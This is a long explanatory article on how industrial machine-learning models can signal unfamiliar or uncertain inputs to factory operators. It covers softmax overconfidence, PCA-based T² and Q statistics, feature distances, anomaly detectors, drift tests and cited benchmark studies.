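# Uncertainty indicators in industrial AI: how models signal unfamiliar inputs to machine operators

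## Why a factory model needs to say when an input is unfamiliar

Manufacturers use machine-learning models to inspect parts, forecast process values, diagnose machines and guide robots. These models learn from examples, called training data, rather than following rules written by an engineer. An uncertainty indicator is a signal that accompanies a model's output and warns that the output may be unreliable. The warning matters most when an input is unlike the training data, because the model can then be badly wrong while its output looks normal. The operator, who has to act on the output, runs or supervises a machine, an inspection station or a process and usually has no training in machine learning.

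Early forms of AI have been in factories for more than 40 years, but according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, adoption in the European Union remains modest and highly fragmented. Drug and electronics makers lead, while makers of food, textiles and basic metals lag. Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* show that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. These figures cover every sector, and the most common use was analysing text, so they are a poor guide to how many firms use a model on the shop floor.

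### Four uses and the people who work with them

In camera inspection, a camera photographs each part, and a model sorts the images into good and defective or names the defect. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, describes how operators work with such a model in electronics assembly. For smaller or simpler products, the model flags possible defects. The operator at the end of the line checks the product against inspection forms and reference pictures, decides whether it passes, and is responsible for that decision. The OECD lists changing light, subtle defects, and high rates of both false alarms and misses among the known problems with camera inspection.

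Forecasting models work on streams of readings such as temperature, pressure and flow. A control-room operator uses the forecast to adjust the process before it leaves its target range. In a pulp mill's digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips into pulp, an adjustment takes several hours to show any effect, so a bad forecast may go unnoticed for about as long. Some of these models, called soft sensors, estimate a quantity that no instrument measures. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) explains that cost and practical constraints often prevent plants from installing a physical sensor at every critical point, so software infers the missing value from the available readings. The operator then has no gauge to check the estimate against. Similar models predict product quality before it is measured. Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive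 Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, describe one at the chemicals company Merck that predicts the quality of a chip-making chemical before production starts, so that staff can choose which lots of raw material to combine.

In machine fault diagnosis, a model identifies faults from sensor readings of vibration, sound or electrical power. A vibration analyst reads such signals, works out which alarms indicate real problems, and plans maintenance accordingly. *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (Eslaminia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied ultrasonic metal welding, a process that joins battery packs for electric cars. The data came from a displacement sensor, a power sensor, an acoustic emission sensor and a microphone on the welding machine.

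Robot handling mostly means bin picking, in which a robot takes loose parts out of a container and a person steps in when it gets stuck. In *Picking Bins Empty*, a study from Mercedes-Benz and several German research institutes, Töper, Yelvande and colleagues (2026) name three ways perception can fail. The software can miss a part, misjudge how it lies, or locate it correctly but have no stored grip that can reach it. Their conventional baseline reached a bin clearance rate of only 50.9%, and layered fallbacks raised it to 100%. Individual grasps rarely fail in recent systems. For example, *Pickalo* (2026) reports grasp success of 96% to 99% at about 600 picks an hour. But even a 97% success rate at that pace means about 18 failed grasps an hour.

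The operators in these four jobs differ a good deal in what they know and how much time they have, but they share a problem that the EXPLAIN Project ran into repeatedly. AI models often give a prediction with no indication of how uncertain it is, which can mislead the person reading it.

### Why the model answers anyway

A camera model for metal castings might have three possible answers: good, scratch and dent. Engineers collect a few thousand images and label each with the right answer. Training software runs an image through the model, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of these adjustments, the model gets most of its training images right, along with new images that resemble them. The trained model is a formula that turns any image of the right size into three scores, one per answer, so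 it also gives three scores for an image of a cracked casting or a glove left on the belt.

The usual last step hides the problem further. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, leaving no share for "none of these". Only the gaps between the scores affect the result. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the first answer a share of 97.6%, and so do scores of −5, −9 and −10, although all three are low.

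In *Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, a seminar from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, Bosco (2026) demonstrated the effect with a classifier trained only on handwritten digits. Bosco gave it handwritten Japanese characters, small colour photographs and pure noise. The classifier assigned each input to one of the ten digits, and for most of the characters and photographs its top share was close to 100%. Bosco describes the top share as an answer to "which known class wins?" that doesn't show whether the input is familiar.

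Models that return a number behave much the same way. The Merck model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts a new batch into a group of past batches and returns that group's average result, and the forest averages the trees' results. If a raw material's properties are far outside the record, the forest still returns an average of past results, so its prediction stays within the range of its training data even if the real product's result does not.

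### Four conditions that call for a warning

A new type of defect is the clearest example of an unfamiliar input, which researchers call out-of-distribution. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) contrasts closed-set detection, which assumes that the training data covers every kind of defect, with open-set detection, which allows for kinds that turn up later. Factories routinely produce new kinds. In ultrasonic welding, as Eslaminia and colleagues point out, a worn tool or a change in the material can cause a fault that nobody has labelled, and a model with a fixed list of faults then returns a wrong one. A good production line also makes few bad parts, so engineers have few defects to train on. For *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues inspected the printed chassis of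 Philips shavers, starting with 50 real images across three defect types. They warn that a model with so few samples may confidently give a new defect a known label.

Now suppose the casting has a scratch almost exactly as deep as the tolerance allows, and the training data contains thousands of scratches. This input is ambiguous. Two experienced inspectors may disagree about it, and *PB-IAD* (2025) notes that whether a scratch is pronounced enough to count as a defect can be subjective. Chip makers have the same problem with wafer maps, which show which chips on a silicon disc failed their tests. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) cites maps labeled "Center" that an expert could just as reasonably label "Donut" or "Local". More training data of the same kind usually does not help with an ambiguous input, but it often helps with an unfamiliar one.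 Bosco uses the standard terms aleatoric uncertainty, for noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, for the model's lack of knowledge.

An unstable output is a fault in the model's answer more than in the part. For example, a model may label a casting "good", then label it "dent" when the same casting passes under the camera again turned by one degree. Any inspector would give the same answer both times. Retraining the model on the same data from a different random starting point can also change how it classifies some parts. Borderline parts are the most likely to change class, so ambiguity and instability often occur together, but a model can also give inconsistent answers on a part that every inspector finds easy.

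Drift is a change in the stream of inputs over time. As the lamp above the belt ages, the images grow a little darker each month without any single image looking strange. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) describes a station for magnetic tiles where ageing sensors, seasonal light and new batches of material slowly change what a normal tile looks like. Drift can also be sudden. Gao and colleagues used five years of data from roughly 1,200 batches, during which a supplier moved production of one raw material to another site. About 30% of the batches reflect the move. In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) add causes that are easy to overlook, including a new factory layout, a recalibrated sensor and the habits of different operators.

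The same team measured the effects of drift using 36 months of data from 16 gas sensors on an industrial test rig. They trained common types of model to identify which of six gases was present, using half of the data from the first ten months, then tested them on the other half and on the remaining 26 months. On the early data, the models' confidence matched their accuracy well. On the later data, accuracy fell steeply for every model and confidence no longer matched it, though random forests held up better than the rest. The size of the mismatch also varied more between training runs. This is one dataset with ageing chemical sensors, and a well-kept camera station might fare better.

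Gao and colleagues distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between an input and the right answer. Checks on the inputs cannot detect concept drift. For example, a small process improvement can alter how a raw material affects the product while measurements of the raw material stay the same. The model's output can then be wrong even though every input looks familiar. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) treats concept drift as the most important kind for keeping a plant model up to date, because a model that engineers once validated may no longer describe the plant.

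A test on motor faults in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) suggests that one score may not be enough to detect both unfamiliar inputs and a model's own mistakes. The benchmark used vibration and sound recordings of motors in six states of health, with four states in the training data and two held back as unfamiliar. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar recording, the method that best separated the two kinds ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. It was also the worst of all the methods at detecting its own mistakes, scoring 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

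### An abnormal part and an abnormal input

Many camera stations already include something called an "anomaly detector", but it usually serves a different purpose from an uncertainty indicator. The detector learns from images of good parts and gives a high score to any part that deviates from them. A high score therefore means that the part is abnormal, whereas an uncertainty indicator has to show that the input is abnormal for the model. Either can be true without the other. A casting with an ordinary scratch is an abnormal part, but it is a familiar input for a model that learned from thousands of scratches. Under a new lamp, even a sound casting is an unfamiliar input.

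The term "anomaly detection" is ambiguous. *PB-IAD* applies "anomaly" to the manufactured product, while *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), which deals with inspection robots, uses it for anything unlike what the robot encountered in training. A plant that orders "anomaly detection" could therefore get a system that detects anomalies in its products or one that detects unfamiliar inputs.

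The anomaly detector is also a model trained on its own data, and a high score can mean either a defective part or an unfamiliar image. Muhamath (2026) writes in *ShiftSplit-AD* that distance from normality "does not identify the cause of that distance". Muhamath set a detector's alarm to flag 5% of clean images of good bottles, then added artificial camera noise to the images, and the detector flagged every good bottle. This is an extreme result from one product and synthetic noise, but the detector also struggled with photographs of aircraft-engine blades that had real changes in light and viewpoint. It gave a defective blade a higher score than a good one in 68% of pairs, compared with about 99% for four other products in clean test images.

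Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) found in *NFAD* that the product's and the camera's contributions to the score are thoroughly entangled, because largely the same features respond to defects and to lighting and background. They could still filter out enough of the disturbance to rank 91% of the blade pairs correctly. That is a large gain for inspection and gives a better verdict on the part, but it does not tell the operator whether the input was familiar to the model.

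At the shaver station, an anomaly detector first checks whether the chassis deviates from good ones. A separate classifier then classifies the defect and estimates its own uncertainty, so that doubtful units go to a person. The design looks sensible, but Sapoutzoglou and colleagues have tested the classifier on only 24 real images and have not yet evaluated the whole chain. Another weakness is that units the anomaly detector accepts never reach the classifier, so they get no uncertainty estimate.

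### A station that checks 10,000 parts

A camera station might check 10,000 castings in an eight-hour shift, about one every three seconds. If 50 of them are unlike anything in the training data, one arrives about every ten minutes. Some may have a new kind of defect, and others may be sound parts with an odd reflection or a film of coolant. The model labels all 10,000 as good, scratch or dent, so without an indicator the operator cannot tell which 50 were unfamiliar.

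A warning about any one of them has to pass through four steps:

1. Detection: software computes a number for each image, for example a novelty score, which expresses how far the image lies from the training data.
2. Threshold: engineers choose the value at which that number raises a flag, knowing that some of the other 9,950 parts will cross it too.
3. Display: the station presents the flag in a form that the operator notices and understands within the few seconds available.
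4. Response: someone pulls the part, looks at it again or stops the line, and the plant has decided beforehand who that is.

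## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

Process engineers computed novelty scores long before factories used neural networks. Their method, principal component analysis, is still standard in chemical plants. It produces two statistics, and most newer scores for images and vibration signals are variations on one of them.

### Two statistics from the process industries

Readings from sensors on the same process tend to vary together. In a closed vessel, pressure rises with temperature, so a high temperature with a low pressure is unusual even if each value is common by itself. Principal component analysis learns such patterns from records of normal operation. Software first standardises each sensor's readings by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. It then finds the direction in which the readings vary most, then the direction that accounts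 for most of the remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and λ is the variance along each one. The engineer keeps the first k components and treats the rest as noise.

For a new reading z from m sensors, the software computes its position t along each kept component. It then rebuilds the reading from those positions alone, which gives an approximation ẑ. The two statistics are:

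T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

Q = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (zₘ − ẑₘ)²

Hotelling's T² measures how far a reading lies from the centre of normal operation, scaling the distance in each direction by how much normal readings vary in that direction. Q is the squared difference between the reading and the model's reconstruction of it. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) relates T² to variation within known operating bounds and Q to events that break the usual correlations between sensors.

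Suppose the temperature and pressure sensors have a correlation of 0.9. The main component is the direction in which both rise together, with a variance of 1.9. In the other direction, one rises while the other falls, and the variance is only 0.1. The engineer keeps only the main component. A reading of (1.5, 1.5) means both sensors are 1.5 standard deviations above average. Its position on the main component is (1.5 + 1.5)/√2, or about 2.12, so T² is 2.12²/1.9, or about 2.4. The reading rebuilt from that component matches the original exactly, so Q is 0.

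A reading of (1.5, −1.5) has position 0 on the main component, so T² is 0. The rebuilt reading is (0, 0), so Q is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, which is 45 times the normal residual variance of 0.1. Neither sensor's value is unusual on its own, since about 13% of normal readings on a bell curve lie at least that far from the average. Separate alarm limits on the two sensors would miss the problem, and so would T². For this reason, *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using both statistics together.

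In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) applied the method to a simulated acetone plant. Their monitor tracks 42 values: 34 process measurements and the outputs of eight automatic controllers. The controller outputs matter because a controller can temporarily mask a fault by compensating for it. They fitted the analysis to 3,040 samples of normal operation, some at reduced throughput, and kept 23 components that explain 95.6% of the variance. The monitor confirms a fault when either statistic stays above its limit for three samples in a row.

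It also ranks the sensors by their contribution to the two statistics. An operator can do little knowing only that 42 values are jointly unusual, but can start by checking a short list of suspect sensors. Statisticians have long worked on this step, and *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (2009) reviews several ways of tracing an alarm back to its variables.

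Vyas and Mercangöz built their monitor to detect faults in the plant, but the same two numbers can also serve as a novelty score for a forecasting model or soft sensor if the engineer fits them to the model's training data. Calculating them takes only normal data and very little computing power. Their main weakness is that the components describe only straight-line relationships. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* notes that simple statistical methods struggle with noisy data, patterns over time and large numbers of variables. A small colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000 values, and moving the casting slightly changes many of them.

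### Distances inside a neural network

A neural network processes the photograph in layers, reducing it to a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. The second-to-last layer holds these features, and the last layer computes the class scores from them. Two images that the network treats alike have similar features, so engineers can measure the distance between images using their features instead of their pixels.

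The Mahalanobis distance is the closest relative of T². Engineers run all the training images through the network and record the features f. For each class they compute the average μ, and they also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The squared distance of a new image from a class is

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

and the novelty score is the distance to the nearest class. This is T² with every component kept. In the two-sensor example, D² is about 2.4 for the reading (1.5, 1.5) and 45 for (1.5, −1.5), so a single number catches both kinds of departure. In return, the method needs enough images to estimate Σ. With 512 features the matrix has more than 130,000 separate entries, and a station with as few images as the shaver line cannot estimate them reliably.

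The formula also assumes that each class forms one rounded cloud of points. Bosco warns that real classes are not always so compact. For example, good castings from two suppliers might form two clouds, with the average in the empty space between them. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption by storing the features of the training images and measuring the distance from the new image to, say, the tenth closest. The station has to keep those features in memory and search them for every part.

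Neither score can reflect a difference that the features leave out. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because nothing in the training had required the network to tell them apart. When a dog was compared with a familiar image, the Mahalanobis distance ranked the dog as stranger only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A casting model could fail in the same way. If colour never helped it to separate scratches from dents, a casting discoloured by overheating might have the same features as a good one.

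In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) labelled foreign marks by colour in 11,355 medical images. When marks were hard to detect, detectors usually did better on those that resembled the region the model relied on for its diagnosis. The team swapped the colours of marks to check that the datasets had not caused the difference. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on machined parts, but an engineer could do so cheaply by putting marks of several colours on good castings.

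How a network was trained also affects the score. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image models and found that the pairing of model and detector alone explained more than 20% of the variation in performance. Training methods that raised a model's accuracy sometimes made detection worse. A plant that retrains its inspection model therefore has to test the detector again, even if the detector's software has not changed. Results also transfer poorly between fields. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that many detectors performed very differently on medical and industrial benchmarks than in the settings they were developed for. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) built *ICONIC-444* to improve industrial testing, photographing objects on a prototype sorting machine. Their collection has 3.1 million images in 444 classes,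 with unfamiliar objects graded from nearly familiar to very strange.

### Patches, reconstructions and energy

A scratch may cover one thousandth of an image and hardly change the features of the whole, so patch methods compare small areas. PatchCore, a widely used example, runs images of good parts through a network already trained on general photographs and stores a representative sample of the patch features. It then compares each patch of a new image with the closest stored patch. The largest distances determine the score, and a map of the distances shows the operator where to look. PaDiM, a related method, saves memory by storing a statistical summary of the normal patches.

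These methods need only images of good parts, which suits a line that makes few bad ones. EfficientAD also needs only good parts but works differently. It trains one small network to match another's outputs on images of those parts. If the two networks' outputs differ on a new image, that image is probably unlike the training images. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues chose EfficientAD for the shaver line because it runs in milliseconds and uses little memory, and because they wanted a first check that did not depend on how well their few defect images represented all possible defects.

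All three treat everything in the stored images as normal and everything else as suspicious. If a defect goes unnoticed in the "good" images, the detector learns to accept it, and a change in lighting can make every patch look suspicious.

Reconstruction methods extend Q to curved patterns. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then produces a reconstruction. Engineers train it on normal data and use the average squared difference between input and output as the score. Bosco trained an autoencoder on vibration data from a healthy motor at seven speeds between 1,800 and 3,960 revolutions per minute, to detect an unbalanced or misaligned disc. Bosco also ran it at 2,300 revolutions per minute, a speed absent from the training data, and through a sweep of speeds. A high error at 2,300 would correctly indicate an unfamiliar input but would be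 a false alarm about the motor's condition.

If the middle layer is too wide, the autoencoder learns to copy almost anything, so it also rebuilds unfamiliar inputs well, particularly those close to the training data. This failure is harder to notice than the opposite one. Similarly, some models that directly estimate the probability of an input assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

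Energy scores start from the class scores that the network already produces. For scores z₁ to zₙ, the energy is

E = −log(exp z₁ + exp z₂ + … + exp zₙ)

and a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Unlike softmax, energy depends on the overall level of the scores: it is −5.02 for scores of 5, 1 and 0, and 4.98 for scores of −5, −9 and −10. The calculation costs almost nothing and needs no stored images, so engineers can add it to an existing model.

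Energy fails when an unfamiliar input produces high scores, such as a dog that the network classifies as a cat. It also ignores how the scores are distributed across classes. Scores of 4.33, 4.33 and 0 have an energy of −5.03, almost the same as 5, 1 and 0, although two classes tie in the first set. To detect ambiguity between classes, engineers need a different method, such as an ensemble, which compares the outputs of several models, or conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible answers.

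### Comparing a window of inputs with the training data

None of these scores is well suited to detecting slow drift, such as the effect of an ageing lamp. A drift test compares a group of recent inputs with the training data. Suppose 50% of the training images have a brightness below 120, but 80% of the images of the last hour's castings do, a gap of 30 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest such gap over all brightness values. Another common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which the recent values would have to move to match the training values.

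*Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024), from the German software-engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes how to use the distance between inputs and training data to estimate how much accuracy a model has lost. A distance of 0.3, for example, does not measure that loss by itself. The institute's engineers added effects such as blur and fog to test images for a traffic-sign model. They divided the images into 1,500 batches of 50 and recorded the model's error rate on each batch and the batch's statistical distance from the training data, measured on the principal components of the network's features. They then fitted a curve through these points to convert any new distance into an uncertainty between 0 and 1.

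The uncertainty stayed between 0 and 0.11 on ten batches of ordinary traffic signs and between 0.88 and 1 on photographs of house numbers. In a second trial, which used a model that detects people, it reached at most 0.15 on familiar batches and ranged from 0.43 to 0.47 on street scenes from another collection. The scores for familiar and unfamiliar images did not overlap in either trial, but swapping one image collection for another changes the input much more than an ageing lamp does. The curve also reflects only the kinds of damage that the engineers thought to simulate.

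A smaller window reacts faster to drift but gives a noisier estimate. At one casting every three seconds, a window of 50 castings fills in two and a half minutes, while a window of 1,200 takes an hour. A single cracked part barely changes the result at either size, so a station needs a score for each part as well as a drift test. It also needs the production schedule, because the software would otherwise register a planned change of product as drift.

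### Two industrial tests

In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) tested a model on unfamiliar inputs from gas metal arc welding, in which an electric arc melts a continuously fed wire to join metal sheets. The model uses the current and voltage to classify each stretch, or cycle, of the weld as satisfactory or not. They trained it on 48,758 cycles from overlap joints, where one sheet lies on the other, and used all 104,531 cycles from T-joints only for testing. Heat spreads differently in a T-joint, which subtly changes the electrical signals. More than half of the T-joint cycles were satisfactory, so an unfamiliar input was not necessarily a bad weld.

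The model converts the signal into a sequence of codes from a fixed list and predicts each code from the ones before it. The novelty score is the average surprise:

S = −(1/T) × [log p(z₁) + log p(z₂ | z₁) + … + log p(z_T | all earlier codes)]

where T is the number of codes and p is the probability that the model gave to the code that actually came. The team compared this score with seven others and rated them on a scale of its own. The code-prediction score got 0.35, a measure of how little evidence supports any class got 0.34, the top softmax share 0.30 and reconstruction error 0.28. The Mahalanobis distance came last on the same model with 0.05. Over five training runs the winning result varied by about 0.08, so its lead over the runner-up means little.

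The rating is 1 − U/(1.5 × F), where F is the model's performance on familiar data and U its performance on unfamiliar data. A model that does equally well on both gets 0.33, so by this measure even the best score, rated 0.35, separated the two kinds of data only slightly. The rating is not a detection rate, and it does not measure how many T-joint cycles a flag would catch or how many overlap cycles it would flag by mistake.

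The study also found that the autoencoder rebuilt the T-joint signals well even though the quality predictions got worse, which shows the copying failure described above in real factory signals. In a simulation of 53 successive production stages, the score triggered retraining at only 17, and after about the twentieth stage the model performed roughly as well as one retrained at every stage. Since each label requires someone to cut a weld open, a score that separates the data poorly can still save a lot of work.

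The BowTie benchmark measures how well detectors find the other kind of abnormality, defects in the product. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) tested 19 anomaly detectors on small reflective metal parts from work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They used 1,224 images, 94 of which showed defects such as gouges, nicks and embedded particles. The images fall into three groups with different colouring, and for each group the detectors learned from about 300 images of good parts and then sorted around 50 test images.

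The table shows macro F1 scores for six of the detectors. Macro F1 reflects both missed defects and false alarms, gives good and defective parts equal weight, and equals 1 for a perfect result.

| Detector | How it scores a part | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | one network imitating another | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| PatchCore | stored patches | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
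| PaDiM | statistical summary of patches | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| CFlow | estimated probability | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Dinomaly | reconstruction | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| GANomaly | reconstruction | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

No detector performed best in every test, and the type of method did not reliably predict performance. Dinomaly and GANomaly, for example, both rely on reconstruction but performed differently. Small choices also had large effects, as when converting the images to greyscale cut CFlow's result by 0.44 in group 1 and raised it by 0.56 in group 2. The exact ranking is not very reliable because the test sets are small. Group 2 had only ten defective parts, so each additional miss lowers the detection rate by ten percentage points.

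Szklarzewski and colleagues suspected that some training images labeled "good" showed defects. They removed every training image that at least six of the 19 detectors considered abnormal and retrained the detectors. PatchCore's score rose from 0.50 to 0.76 in group 2 but fell from 0.82 to 0.72 in group 3, and some other detectors also got worse. The removed images probably included both hidden defects and unusual but sound parts that the detectors needed in training. The team recommends that an expert review such images instead of deleting them all.

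*A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) found a similar problem with labels. Most of its detector's apparent false alarms were real defects that the human inspectors had overlooked. The detector missed 6 of 96 defective sensors, mostly because the heat damage was very faint or close to the edge.

The BowTie team left out a tray of 136 images because their colouring and zoom did not match the rest. An uncertainty indicator should flag unfamiliar images like these. In this case people spotted them, and the benchmark did not test whether any of the 19 detectors would have.

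### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A novelty score measures how unfamiliar an input is, but an operator mostly wants to know whether the model's answer is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how many of a model's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which test images were unfamiliar. They tried 27 sets of unfamiliar images on two networks. When the unfamiliar images belonged to entirely new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse when the images were of known classes but brightened, blurred or otherwise altered.

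The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. One network classified 94% of the original images correctly, and 80% after a moderate increase in brightness. A detector that flags every brightened image would therefore flag a correct answer four times out of five. Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a detector by the errors it catches. The choice of test matters because the best detector of unfamiliar images was not always the best detector of errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several later studies with the same result.

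For a new type of defect, however, the two goals coincide, because every answer the model can give is wrong and a flag is therefore always justified. The objection is stronger for changes in lighting, camera position or material, which the model may handle well.

Li and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2025, arguing that most detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Feature distances measure whether the network's internal representation is unusual, and class scores measure whether the output is split between known classes. An ambiguous image splits the output even if it is familiar, while an image of a dog may be assigned clearly to one class even if the network was never trained on dogs. Across 14 image networks, they set the threshold for output-based scores so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60%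 of the unfamiliar images also passed.

They also tested how much feature distances could be improved. Using only the most informative directions among the features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, and engineers cannot choose them in advance for a defect they have never seen. Even a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images could not separate the two completely.

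Training a model on some unfamiliar examples may not teach it to recognise others. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice. Training a network to be unsure about outside examples also reduced its accuracy on altered but recognisable images by more than 10%. This makes the method a poor choice for a station where an ageing lamp alters the images but leaves them recognisable. Good test results after such training can also mislead. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes one apparent improvement to the detector having learned to recognise a particular image collection.

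Some of the failures come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting that mistake raised the share of pairs the detector ranked correctly from 33% to 91%. The paper still agrees about the underlying limitation with Li and colleagues, who accept that training on many classes first usually helps. However, the largest network they tested still had an error of over 5% that no feature distance could remove.

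Most of this evidence comes from collections of everyday photographs. A factory camera photographs one product from one angle, which ought to make a real change easier to detect. Patch methods also take their features from a network trained on a wide range of images, so they depend less on what a three-class casting model learned. Despite these advantages, the Mahalanobis distance performed poorly in the welding study, which is a reason to test a detector on the plant's own data before relying on it.

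*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes identifying the internal features that a landing model's output depends on. If those features are absent for an image, the system should discard the prediction, even when the image looks normal and the output is confident. For a casting model, the equivalent would be to check that it predicts "scratch" because of features of a scratch and not because of a reflection.

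As with the anomaly detectors, a high novelty score does not indicate its cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores of several kinds of unfamiliar image. Each kind's scores were distinct from those of familiar images but overlapped heavily with those of the other unfamiliar kinds, whichever detector was used. An operator who sees a high score for a casting therefore cannot tell from it whether to inspect the part, wipe the lens or replace the lamp.

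## Estimating how uncertain or unstable the model's own output is

Novelty scores describe the input, while other methods estimate how likely the model's answer is to be wrong, or to change when something irrelevant changes. The measure that needs the least extra computation is the top softmax share, which classifiers already produce. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) uses it as the confidence score in a system that identifies six types of defect on steel, but warns that the score may not match the probability that the answer is right. The scores were far too low on the paper's test images, where the model identified 268 of 270 defects correctly but gave only 33 of its answers a score of 90% or more. On unfamiliar inputs, softmax scores are often too high.

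### Softmax confidence far from the training data

For class scores z₁ to zₙ, the softmax share of class i is

pᵢ = exp zᵢ / (exp z₁ + exp z₂ + … + exp zₙ)

If a softmax classifier gives three classes scores of 5, 1 and 0, the first class's share is 148.4/152.1, or 97.6%. Each extra point of lead over another class multiplies the ratio between their shares by about 2.7. With two classes, a five-point lead gives the higher-scoring class more than 99%. Training raises the correct class's score on the training images, but it doesn't limit how far one class can lead on other images.

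Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the top class's lead can grow without limit in a very common type of network. A ReLU network consists of simple units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, the whole network is a straight-line formula. Each combination of active and inactive units covers one region of possible inputs, and a straight path can cross a region only once. Because there are finitely many regions, an input multiplied by an ever larger factor eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every class score rises or falls in a straight line. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes, the gap between the top class and the rest keeps widening, and the top class's share tends to 100%.

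Suppose a network distinguishes healthy bearings from worn ones, and the gap between its two scores equals the vibration amplitude. The higher-scoring class gets 73% of the probability at an amplitude of 1, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10. A misconfigured sensor that multiplies every reading by ten would therefore turn a doubtful answer into a near-certain one. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfident networks, doesn't solve this because the gap still grows with the amplitude.

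The proof concerns inputs that can grow indefinitely. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly cover photographs, because pixel values are limited, although Bosco's digit classifier gave near-certain answers on photographs too. As a remedy, Hein's group trained networks to spread their shares evenly on noise images. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

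Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a smaller change keeps the top share below 100% when there are two classes. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight, the numbers that training adjusts. They replaced the weights in the last layer with a bell curve of plausible values and averaged the answers over it. If φ is the list of features, μ the average weights and Σ their covariance, the gap between the two scores becomes approximately

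z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

As the features grow, the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate, so z levels off. In the bearing example, with one feature whose weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the winning share is 70% at an amplitude of 1 and 82% at 5, and it levels off at about 83%. Engineers can fit the bell curve to a trained network without retraining it, and the winning class stays the same.

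That ceiling depends on how uncertain the weights are, and more training data makes them less uncertain. With a variance of 0.1, the ceiling in the example rises to 99.4%. Li and colleagues observed the same effect in a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance at this approached that of an ordinary network. A plant that keeps adding images of known defects would gradually weaken this protection.

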